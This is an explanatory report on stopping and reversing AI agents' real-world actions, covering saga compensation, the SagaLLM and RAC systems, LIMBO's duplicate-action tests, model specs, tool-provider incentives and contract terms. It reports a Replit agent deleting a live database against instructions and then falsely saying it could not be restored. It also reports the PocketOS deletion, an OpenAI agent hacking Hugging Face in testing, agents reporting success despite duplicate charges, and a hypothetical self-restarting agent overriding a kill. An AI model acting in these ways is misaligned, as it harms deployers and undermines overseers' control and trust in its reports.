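The most important difference is that kill functionality in trading applies only to orders that nobody has accepted. If an order has been filled, CME Group rejects the cancellation as "Too Late to Cancel". The European Commission's rules require venues to be able to revoke completed trades when their own systems malfunction, but not when a member's program stops running. Many agent actions are more like completed trades than open orders, since an email arrives within seconds and a hotel may confirm a room at once. Expiry can help only if the provider offers a provisional version of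 the action, such as a room held for an hour before the booking becomes final.

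## Compensation: reversing what has already happened

A hotel booking that is already final remains in force after the agent is killed, so somebody has to compensate by cancelling it. A killed agent may leave several bookings and payments, so whoever cleans up has to know which ones to reverse and in what order.

The usual method comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a *saga*, to keep it from holding on to database resources and delaying shorter transactions. Other users' transactions can run between these smaller ones. If the saga can't finish, the database system runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done.

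Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this pattern to AI agents and write a saga as:

*T*₁, *T*₂, ..., *T*ₙ, *C*ₙ, ..., *C*₂, *C*₁

Here *T*ᵢ is a step and *C*ᵢ is the action that compensates for it. If step *j* fails, the system runs the compensating actions from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁. In the trip example, if the card charge were declined, the system would cancel the hotel and then the flight. It works in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens an account with a hotel chain and books a room through it, closing the account first could make the booking impossible to cancel.

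The formula assumes that step *j* had no effect, but a step interrupted by a hard kill may have taken effect. If the kill interrupts the card charge, the payment may need a refund as well. The clean-up therefore has to start by establishing the final outcome of the interrupted step. Otherwise, it might send the hotel a cancellation while the booking is still in progress, get a reply that no such booking exists, and move on just before the hotel creates it.

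In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the database system guarantees that the compensations run. No single database can do this when the steps belong to an airline, a hotel and a payment service. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* also uses a trip as its example, and assigns the job to a separate trip service that calls each of the others. An agent's framework is the closest equivalent to that trip service.

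### Offsetting an effect is not restoring a state

A database can restore a record by putting back its old value, but most compensations only offset an effect. Suppose the agent's €400 charge overdraws the traveller's account and the bank adds a €25 fee. A €400 refund leaves the traveller €25 short, and the payment service that issues it can't detect the fee. Likewise, a colleague who read the agent's first email may already have booked a seat on the same flight by the time a correction arrives. Sagas always carry this risk, because each step takes effect before anyone knows whether the whole task will succeed.

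Restoring an old value can also do harm. If an agent cuts a price from €100 to €80 and an employee later changes it to €90, restoring the €100 price overwrites the employee's change. The clean-up program should first check that the value is still the one the agent left, and ask a person if it isn't.

Some effects have no useful compensation. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make people forget a leaked salary list. Staging is the only protection against these effects.

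### Longer tasks are harder to reverse

Suppose each compensation works 98% of the time and failures are independent. The chance that five of them all work is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. It falls to 82% for ten steps and 67% for twenty. An agent that has to cancel twenty bookings after a failed task would therefore leave at least one in place about a third of the time.

Failures are rarely independent in practice. One expired credential can block every cancellation at the same provider. If each step still succeeds 98% of the time, this clustering makes a completely clean reversal more likely than the formula predicts, but a failed reversal leaves more actions in place.

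Retrying helps if the failures are temporary, but not if a hotel refuses to cancel because the deadline has passed. If a second attempt also has an independent 98% chance of succeeding, each compensation succeeds 99.96% of the time and all five succeed 99.8% of the time. But a refund is a payment too, so the clean-up program needs saved idempotency keys for its own requests.

### Who cleans up when the agent is dead

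Whoever runs the compensations needs a durable list of the agent's effects, credentials that still work, and authority to spend money on the reversal. Each of the three candidates starts with a different subset of these.

| Who runs the compensation | List of effects | Credentials | Authority to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework process that outlives the agent | Reads the saved log | Needs its own, because the deployer may have revoked the agent's | Has only what the deployer granted in advance |
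| The tool provider | Knows the effects in its own service | Needs none for its own service | Can waive its own fee, but needs the customer's instruction to cancel |
| The deployer's staff | Depend on the framework's report | Can usually sign in to the company's accounts | Have it or can ask a manager |

A framework clean-up process is the fastest of the three, if it doesn't run on the machine that just failed. It also needs confirmation that the kill was final. If another copy of the framework restarts the task, the clean-up process might cancel the hotel booking while the new agent is charging the card for it. The framework can prevent this by letting only one process control a task at a time, and by reversing the work only after the operator has marked the task as abandoned.

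The tool provider decides whether a reversal is possible. It can offer a cancellation request that works without the original agent and states the fee before anyone accepts the cancellation. A provider could also let the deployer cancel everything a particular agent created, much as trading firms must be able to identify and cancel the orders from one program. But the hotel doesn't know that the airline sold out of seats or that the agent has stopped running, so somebody else has to decide whether the booking is still wanted.

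Staff are slow, but they can phone a hotel and negotiate. They can also decide that the traveller should go after all, and then finishing the task may be cheaper than reversing it. Their delay matters when a right to cancel expires. If an agent stops on Friday evening and free cancellation ends on Saturday, an employee who reads the report on Monday will be too late to cancel for free. Chang and Geng's system saves cancellation policies and deadlines along with booking references, which would let the framework list the most urgent items first.

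The deployer can combine the first and last options by setting a limit. For instance, a framework process might cancel anything that costs less than €50 to cancel and leave the rest to an employee. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, recommends having a tested rollback procedure and identifying irreversible effects before switching on a new version. The same advice suits a deployer giving an agent its first company card, since a trial cancellation would reveal a missing permission before a real cancellation is needed.

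### How SagaLLM assigns the work

Chang and Geng's SagaLLM is software that sits between an application and the language models that carry out its tasks. It pairs each booking with a cancellation and records which steps depend on others. If a step fails, it uses those records to determine what to reverse. Chang and Geng argue that compensation remains reliable even when the original agents are unavailable, because the records are kept outside the models' working memory. That would include a hard kill, but their experiments did not test one.

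The experiments, from March 2025, used four scheduling problems and four models. In one problem, friends had to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and an accident at 1 p.m. tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver setting out for the airport at about 1 p.m., although under the original plan he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that makes this kind of error about what has already happened could easily cancel the wrong booking.

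The experiments offer little evidence about compensation itself. The problems involved rearranging schedules rather than cancelling purchases, and Chang and Geng describe individual plans without giving success rates. They also write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet they call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible.

### How Robust Agent Compensation assigns it

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves more of the work into ordinary code. Its software, also called RAC, attaches to an existing framework and logs each tool call as pending before running it. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the error looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, RAC uses the log to compensate for every completed action in reverse order, then tells the agent what it has undone.

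RAC needs to be told which tool reverses which. A developer can list the pairs in the framework's settings, or the tool provider can add a label to the tool's MCP description, so that "book flight" points to "cancel flight". One label would work for every agent that uses the tool. But the label gives only the name of the reversing tool, and a clean-up process with a spending limit would also need the fee and the deadline.

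If nobody has declared a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one. Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for relying on prompts to find compensations and the details to send with them, since a model may invent either. But in their own tests, RAC also relied on prompts for this by default. They ran seven of the scheduling tasks with pairs entered by hand as well, and in the main results RAC succeeded three times out of three on each task either way. The advantage of declaring pairs in advance is therefore plausible but unproven.

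The tests compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two ordinary agents built in LangGraph, one with extra recovery instructions. On five scheduling problems whose descriptions mentioned the possible failures, nearly every run succeeded, but SagaLLM took far longer and used far more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. On the wedding problem without the accident, SagaLLM took 646 seconds and about 250,000 tokens, while RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens, about the same as the ordinary agent.

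The differences in success were larger on three new tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. In the third, which is closest to the trip example, an agent has to book flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must then cancel the first two. Each cell below gives the successes in three runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

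| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| The third of three bookings fails | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

RAC did best overall, but on the task that most needed compensation it succeeded in only two of six runs. With Gemini, it averaged 15 compensations when two would have been enough. The stronger model did worse on this task, which Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucination. With three runs per cell, chance could explain much of the difference.

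SagaLLM's main weakness was that it kept making new plans. When Perera and colleagues removed its limits for the task with the permanent failure, it went through ten rounds of planning and 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. In a simulation this wastes only computing time, but cancelling and rebooking real hotel rooms could incur a fee every round. A framework should therefore limit both the number of compensations and the money spent on them.

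These results should be treated with some caution. The published SagaLLM code did not run properly, and its authors did not reply to Perera and colleagues, who repaired it themselves. Three of the four RAC authors work at WSO2, the software company that publishes RAC. The RAC paper also reports conflicting results for RAC on one scheduling problem, with three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another. It rejects AppWorld as a test environment on the grounds that tasks there are read-only, but Trofimov and Novikov watched agents place orders in it.

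### What RAC would do after a hard kill

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on failed tool calls, not killed agents. RAC starts a rollback when it detects an error, but a hard kill stops RAC too if it runs inside the agent's process. Perera and colleagues suggest running RAC's recovery manager as a separate service to support frameworks written in other programming languages. This would also let the manager keep running after the agent is killed, but it would need a signal that the agent had stopped, such as the agent failing to renew a lease.

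The log would help at that point because it records both the completed calls and the pending one. The published procedure rolls back only completed actions. In the trip example, it would cancel the flight and the hotel but would not reverse an interrupted card charge, which might be the largest item. Before the rollback, the recovery manager would need a read-back to determine whether the charge went through.

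Another of RAC's rules could leave effects behind. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text, which nobody needs to reverse. But the rule would also treat a bank transfer as having no side effects if no tool could reverse it. It would be safer to list every action that has no compensation for the deployer's staff, unless somebody has declared it harmless.

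RAC's procedure also stops and reports the error to the user when a compensation fails. If the hotel refused to cancel, the flight would stay booked even though the airline would have accepted a cancellation. A framework that recorded dependencies, as SagaLLM does, could do better by continuing with every compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one.

### How rarely research covers reversal

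Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues classified, 27 (6%) exposed any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory or unwind a half-finished workflow. Ding and colleagues consider 6% almost certainly too high as an estimate of how many works can reverse outside effects such as payments. They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count, and it covers research, so it doesn't measure how many commercial products can reverse an action.

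One reason for the shortage may be that reversal depends on many parts of a system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines six ways to interrupt an agent and calls rollback the most demanding. The framework has to save checkpoints and a record of every side effect since the last checkpoint, and the layer that carries out each action has to offer a way to compensate for it. Even then, the design runs the inverse actions only "if available".

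The approach in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) has the same limit. The paper proposes treating a sequence of agent steps as one unit whose effects become visible only after it passes its checks. If the unit fails, the system rolls back or compensates for the effects that are recoverable. The paper identifies outside resources that do not support transactions as a difficulty. Its own system is built for data analysis and discards failed attempts from its workspace before they affect later steps. The paper reports a preliminary 10.6% improvement over leading agents on standard benchmarks, but this measures the quality of analysis, not the ability to cancel a booking at another company.

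### Rewinding data, and the Replit deletion

Products for reversing agents' mistakes focus on data the deployer controls. Rubrik, a data backup company, announced one called Agent Rewind in August 2025. It traces changes to the agent that made them and restores files, databases or settings from earlier copies. Such a product can repair much of the damage from a bad deletion, and it works without the agent. It can't take back a bank transfer or an email, because those effects are in systems the deployer doesn't back up.

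Restoring the deployer's data from a backup can lead to repeated actions, just as restoring an agent from an old checkpoint can. If the deployer restores yesterday's accounts after an agent has paid a supplier, the payment disappears from the records and an employee may pay the invoice again. PocketOS had a similar problem when it restored an old backup and its records no longer matched Stripe's. The deployer should compare the restored data with the framework's log of outside actions before letting anyone resume work.

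A deployer can also lose time by believing that no reversal exists. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. By his account on X, the agent then said a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

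Replit supplied both the agent, which said the deleted database could not be recovered, and the platform that held the database and could restore it. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This makes such a deletion less likely, but when one happens, the deployer still needs a reliable way to find out whether the data can be recovered. The tool provider can show this directly by listing the available restore points on a page that works when the agent is stopped.

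## Model behaviour: what training can and cannot supply

After a hard kill, the model behind the agent makes no further choices, though a deployer can still open a list of restore points. No amount of training lets the model cancel a hotel booking, correct an email or explain what it was doing once it has been stopped. Training can only improve the choices it made before the kill and, if somebody restarts the task, the choices of the agent that takes over.

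### Choices before the kill

A model can save a message as a draft, attach an idempotency key where a tool accepts one, and choose a room with free cancellation. It can also leave steps that are costly to reverse until the others have succeeded. Suppose a trip takes ten minutes to arrange, the hotel charges €60 to cancel, and nobody resumes the task after a kill. If the agent books the hotel after two minutes, a kill at a random moment has an 80% chance of leaving the booking in place, for an average loss of €48. If it books after nine minutes, the chance falls to 10% and the average loss to €6. The only risk in waiting is that the room sells out or the price rises.

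Paying extra for reversibility is harder to justify. If a refundable room costs €10 more and operators kill one task in 100, kills lose an average of only 48 cents per task, even with the early booking. The refundable room may still be worth the extra money because travellers change their plans, but the model can't learn from training how often a particular company's employees do so. A developer can train the model to notice the choice, but the deployer has to specify how much a refundable booking is worth.

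After a restart, the new agent can read the framework's log, look for earlier bookings, and ask a person if it can't tell whether a payment went through. These habits help only if a log exists and somebody restarts the task.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's own errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that agents should fill in details their instructions leave out "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

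OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the two versions, notes that the principle "Control and communicate side effects" has moved from root level to user level. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, whereas only the Model Spec itself can set root-level rules. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do. The new version also gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

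Under a root-level rule, the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule leaves out an action's direct effects, but it already covers them if side effects are defined broadly. The rule addresses a real danger, since the PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

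Some of the new examples closely resemble the trip. In one, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model must propose precise limits, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, before it books a business trip to London. It must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user. In another, the user wants the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

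Limits like these bind an agent only while it runs. The 24-hour limit in the London example would not make a hotel booking lapse after a kill, because the hotel does not know about the limit. The rules on oversight may help more after a kill. Mowshowitz summarises them as requiring the model to support attempts to correct it or shut it down, keep its actions legible, and not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action. For instance, an agent that labels a rented machine with the name of its task makes the machine easier to find after the agent is killed.

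Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) states a broader aim, that its model Claude be helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". The web version, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, lists being "broadly safe" first among its aims and explains this as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. This aim affects whether a kill works, because an agent that scheduled a job to restart itself would override the operator's decision to stop it.

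Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A deployer can more easily check whether a model follows a specific rule, such as staying within a budget, but good character may carry over to cases no rule anticipated. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and is exploring new training methods.

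### Measuring what a model does

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes how it grades a model against the Model Spec. It gives the model a conversation to answer, then passes the answer to a second model, GPT-5 Thinking, along with the Model Spec and a rubric for the rule being tested. The second model scores compliance from 1 to 7 and explains its score. OpenAI takes the median of five scores and converts it to a yes-or-no rating.

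This method suits rules about what a model writes. For side effects, a grader also needs the service's records, because the conversation does not show that a timed-out charge went through 90 seconds later. Li notes that many earlier tests of how agents recover from errors score only whether the task succeeds, so a duplicate action does not lower the agent's score. A developer that trained a model on such a score would not reward it for checking whether the first payment went through before paying again.

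Li's sandbox, LIMBO, avoids this problem with its ledger of effects but doesn't kill agents. To measure the habits that matter for a hard kill, a developer could stop an agent after each step of a task and add up the cost of cleaning up what it left behind. Two models that book the same trip equally well could get very different scores if one books the non-refundable room first.

### Mistaken reports and irreversible actions

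In LIMBO, agents ended each task with a report that gave its status and listed any operations whose outcome was uncertain. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. Agents reported success in 90% of these, and in 80% they also left the list of uncertain operations empty, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

These reports were wrong, but many were not dishonest. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets no sign of trouble. An agent that resends a charge after a timeout can report that it sent the charge twice and got no answer to the first attempt, even if it can't determine whether both went through. A developer can train the model to report this every time. An agent stopped by a hard kill never files a final report, so the model has to make such notes as it works, and the framework has to store them.

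The agents in LIMBO also showed no sign of taking extra care with irreversible actions. After an unclear failure, they sent an email or comment again without checking first in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference could be due to chance, but the test was too imprecise to show that the two rates were about the same.

The agents did better at stopping to ask. When a tool offered no way to check an earlier request, frontier models asked the simulated operator in 87% of the episodes where that request had taken effect or later would. In the pooled results for all models, agents never sent the request again in 84 late commits, and 99% of these ended with every action done exactly once. Despite this caution, agents completed 99% of tasks when the original request had never run.

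Li also tried an operator who never answered. The duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator did answer, so the lack of a reply did not lead agents to repeat more actions. This is encouraging for deployers whose agents work overnight, although some tasks may still be unfinished in the morning because the agent needed an answer.

### How much depends on the instructions

Removing the "exactly once" sentence from LIMBO's tasks affected some of the six models Li tested far more than others. For faults that an immediate read-back could settle, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. Evidently the weaker models relied heavily on the reminder to check, while the frontier models usually checked without it.

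Longer advice achieved less. Li added five sentences about reliability to the instructions given to four models. Duplicates fell from 40% to 32% for the weakest model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. For the other three, they changed by no more than three percentage points, with a slight rise for GPT-6 Sol.

The wording of the tool descriptions also affected the rate of duplicates. Removing every statement about how long a service takes to show recent changes raised it from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that an action was not idempotent did not help; the rate was 24%. Facts that agents could act on seem to have helped more than a general caution, and only the tool provider knows how long its listings take to show changes.

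A safeguard can also make a model less likely to consult the operator. In one condition, Li's software told the model that it would check before allowing any identical retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late commits, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model relied on a check that could not detect requests still in progress. Framework developers who add such a check therefore need to test it with each model, and should not overstate to the model what the check can do.

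### Would better models be enough?

Tool providers might reasonably question the need to build safeguards if models keep improving. LIMBO's results for individual models support part of this argument. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate. It lists OpenAI's models first, starting with the older and smaller ones.

| Model | Faults that a read-back can settle | Late commits | Redelivery |
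|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |

The first column shows that better models can nearly eliminate duplicates when checking reveals what happened. Late commits also caused duplicates less often in OpenAI's newer models. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, since their 95% intervals (13% to 42% and 48% to 79%) do not overlap, but the gap between Astra and GPT-6 Sol could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned episodes, so its figures are less reliable.

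Duplicates from redelivery barely changed, since only an idempotency key can prevent them. Li's proof shows that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late commits, but a better model can cause fewer duplicates by asking a person instead of resending. LIMBO's operator could answer at once from the true record. A real deployer's employee would have to get the answer from the tool provider, so even a more careful model depends on the provider's records.

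The argument for training is stronger for tools whose providers will never change them. Training a model protects its calls to every service it uses, including a small hotel with an old booking form, whereas an idempotency key protects calls to only one service, though from agents running on any model. No tool provider had to change anything to produce the near-zero rates in the first column, and OpenAI or Anthropic can extend such behaviour to thousands of tools in a single release.

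That protection lasts only as long as the deployer keeps using a careful model. A deployer may switch to a cheaper one or tell the agent to go ahead without asking. Models also change quickly. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, shows that the company introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and planned to retire it there in December, with some exceptions. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol in November, after Li's tests. A deployer that relies on a model's behaviour has to retest it after each change, whereas a payment service that honours keys will treat a repeated request the same way whichever model sends it.

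## Why the work is left undone: costs, incentives and contract terms

A payment service that honours idempotency keys protects every customer whose software sends them, but the service alone pays to build and run the feature. Many other safeguards have the same problem, because the party that can build them is often not the one that loses money without them.

### An illustration with invented figures

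Suppose a safeguard would cost a tool provider $200,000 and save 500 deployers $2,000 each, or $1 million in total. If the provider bears only a tenth of those losses, for instance by refunding some customers, the safeguard would save it only $100,000, so it does not build the safeguard.

No single deployer has reason to spend $200,000 to avoid a $2,000 loss. If all 500 deployers paid $400 each, each would come out $1,600 ahead. But the safeguard works for every caller once it exists, so each would do better still by letting the other 499 pay for it.

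The provider's decision depends on details that vary between companies. Each row below changes one thing about the example.

| What changes | Provider's gain | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | No |
| Only half of the deployers use software that sends keys | $50,000 | No |
| The provider bears a quarter of the losses | $250,000 | Yes |
| Fewer complaints also save the provider $150,000 in support work | $250,000 | Yes |
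| A customer worth $120,000 in profit would otherwise leave | $220,000 | Yes |

### What each party would pay and gain

A tool provider's share of the loss depends on what the agent leaves behind. An airline loses sales to abandoned reservations, so it has its own reason to make them expire. A cloud provider earns money from a machine left running, and a hotel may keep the cancellation fee for an unwanted room. A duplicate charge brings in revenue at first but then leads to a refund and perhaps a dispute.

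Durable logs and key handling would take the framework developer engineering time and make the framework somewhat slower. Users notice quickly whether an agent finishes its tasks, and a framework that retries a payment usually finishes, whereas someone has to step in if it stops because it can't tell whether the payment went through. A duplicate charge from the retry appears only later, on a card statement, and the customer may then blame the payment service or the model rather than the framework.

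A model developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, and it benefits from fewer public failures. One headline about the PocketOS deletion, for example, named Claude. The main disincentive is that a model that stops to ask about an uncertain payment can look less capable than one that goes ahead.

The deployer has the strongest reason to act because it usually bears the loss first, but precautions add a cost to every task. If operators kill one task in 100 and each kill costs €60 to clean up, preventing the damage is worth 60 cents per task. An employee paid €40 an hour costs about 67 cents a minute, so spending a minute approving each booking costs more than it saves in cleanup. The approval may still be worthwhile because it also catches ordinary mistakes. Some deployers can pass the loss on to a traveller or customer, which weakens their incentive.

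### Waiting for the other side

Keys are useless until callers send them, and framework developers have little reason to save keys that few tools accept. Li's experiments suggest that tool providers could safely add support for keys first, because agents attached keys almost every time tools offered them. Framework developers would still have to do the work of preserving keys through a hard kill.

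A company that owns both sides, like the one in Pan and Hou's trial, does not have to wait. Payment companies did not have to wait for agents either, because merchants' ordinary programs also need safe retries, so the feature already had customers.

### Safeguards that buyers cannot see

Buyers can compare tools' prices and features more easily than what happens after a kill. With agents, a language model often chooses a tool by reading a list of descriptions. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) altered such descriptions and measured how the models' choices changed. How well a description covered the tool's function had the largest effect on selection (11.6%), followed by its accuracy (8.8%). The other two qualities tested were completeness and conciseness, so the experiment did not establish whether promising safe retries would attract more calls. It does suggest that a provider competing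 for agents' calls should first work on describing what its tool does.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let providers label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat since March 2025. Nearly a year later, a post on the MCP blog reported that no MCP client (the part of an agent's software that connects it to tools) let users filter tools by these labels or displayed them when asking a person to approve a call.

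The labels are also unverified, so a tool labelled read-only may still delete files. A provider that spends $200,000 making its tool safe to repeat can get the same label as one that only claims its tool is safe to repeat.

Safeguards that buyers do notice can drive them away. The same post reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox. A sandbox limits the damage on the agent's own machine but does little about a payment the agent has permission to make. Enterprise customers, by contrast, want more labels than MCP offers. About 17% of users turn on the read-only mode for GitHub's tools, so some customers will accept restrictions without being required to.

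Volunteers have the weakest financial incentive to add safeguards. Someone who publishes a free wrapper for a hotel's booking service would do all the work and receive none of the savings.

Some tools may not last long enough to justify the work of making them kill-safe. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) on the public internet, found that 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) were unreachable about three days after the researchers had confirmed them. It attributes the turnover to short-lived deployments on shared hosting platforms. The study does not show who maintained the servers, and it excludes those that run on a user's own computer. But if an agent is restarted after a long delay, the server it was using may be gone, along with any keys stored there.

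### How many tools have safeguards

There is no good count of how many real tools accept idempotency keys, hold actions as pending, let them expire or offer a way to reverse them. The closest evidence concerns MCP's safety labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers from a random sample, with 2,766 tools between them. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, leaving 58.8% of the tools unlabelled. Hand-picked samples understate this share by 17.3 percentage points because they contain many reference servers, which usually have labels.

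The all-or-nothing pattern suggests that labelling depends more on a developer's habits, or on the software used to build the server, than on the danger of each tool. Labelling also doesn't make a tool safe to repeat. Tools marked as unsafe to repeat count as labelled, and agents can't tell from the standard labels whether a tool accepts a key. Missing labels would do little harm if every client followed MCP's defaults, which treat an unlabelled tool as destructive and unsafe to repeat, but clients vary in how strictly they do this.

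*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathered a much larger collection, 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, to study what the tools do and how much they overlap. Researchers could search it for tools with a key field. The count would be an upper estimate of how many tools honor the key, because a specification can list a key that the service ignores.

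A provider may also have built a safeguard that agents cannot reach, for example if the MCP server they use lets them make a booking but not cancel it. *From REST to MCP* (2025) compared 42 MCP servers with the published APIs of the services behind them. The median server offered 19% of the available operations, and the median fell to 6% for the largest APIs. Only five servers offered every operation. These figures cover operations of all kinds, so they don't show how often safeguards in particular are left out.

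Li believes that many real services accept keys even more rarely than LIMBO's services did before Li added them, but this belief is not based on a survey.

### Reasons to build them anyway

Payment companies have more to gain than most providers from preventing duplicate actions. If a company has to absorb a duplicate charge, or handle complaints from both the merchant and the cardholder, preventing the duplicate saves it money directly. This may be why they have written so much of the clearest documentation on idempotency keys.

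Public criticism can also change incentives, as when Railway extended its deletion delay after Crane's post about PocketOS. But this pressure comes after a loss and works best when the story is dramatic. A traveller who loses €25 to a bank fee is unlikely to attract the same attention.

Large customers can ask for a safeguard before anything goes wrong. In the illustration, one deployer with 100 times the usual losses would save $200,000, enough to pay for the whole safeguard. Smaller deployers would then get it free, unless the provider reserved it for customers on an expensive plan.

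### How contracts divide the loss

The provider's share of the losses depends partly on its contracts. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding assistants, as of February 2026. Two researchers independently classified the clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegated use, then discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

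The companies consistently gave users rights to the output and made them responsible for its accuracy and legality. Treude observes that the contracts treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did on its own. This makes sense for an assistant that suggests code for a programmer to read, but it is harder to defend when an agent can delete a database in nine seconds.

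The next table compares a model developer, an agent product and a company that also runs the service its agent acts on. Its sources are Treude, Anthropic's consumer terms and an extract from Replit's terms published by the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

| Company and role | Automated use | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model developer | The user is responsible for all "Actions", which include operating software | Anthropic's total liability cannot exceed the greater of what the user paid and $100 |
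| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | The user is responsible for evaluating suggestions | The user must cover claims against Anysphere over unauthorised use, broken laws or submitted content |
| Replit, maker of an agent and host of the databases it uses | The user is solely responsible for evaluating AI output before using it | The user must cover any loss Replit suffers from the user's use of the platform |

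Under a cap like Anthropic's, a company can bear an even smaller share of the loss than the illustration assumes. If 500 customers each lost $2,000 and had each paid less than $100, the company would owe at most $50,000 under the contract, or 5% of the total loss. The cap in the table comes from consumer terms, and customers who pay more could recover more.

Small losses are also expensive to pursue individually. All Hands AI's *Terms of Service*, which cover the OpenHands coding agent, require binding arbitration for most disputes and bar customers from bringing claims as a group. A deployer who loses $2,000 may decide that a claim isn't worth the trouble, even if hundreds of others have lost the same amount.

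*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares contracts like these with the products' documentation. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but according to its documentation, the product can do the evaluation itself and record an approval. In the documentation they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show whether a user had evaluated the suggestions. After a bad deletion, the customer could be responsible for a check that neither side can prove took place. The study is a preprint, and other readers refuted five of its eight original claims that something was missing from the documents.

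Contracts could also reward the use of safeguards. OpenAI protects enterprise customers against some claims over its models' output, unless they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A framework developer could similarly cover duplicate charges for deployers that leave its key handling switched on. Loyal Agents, which compared model developers' consumer terms in April 2026, notes that a company selling an agent can accept limited duties to its customers even if the model's developer accepts none.

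### Meta's "solely responsible" clause

On 9 November 2026, the law firm Dickinson Wright warned businesses in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* that a major AI provider's updated Commercial Terms made them "solely responsible" for mistakes made by the provider's AI. The warning matches the title and wording of terms that Meta had proposed that autumn. Those terms would have applied to any business use of Meta's products, including Facebook pages, advertising accounts and WhatsApp Business.

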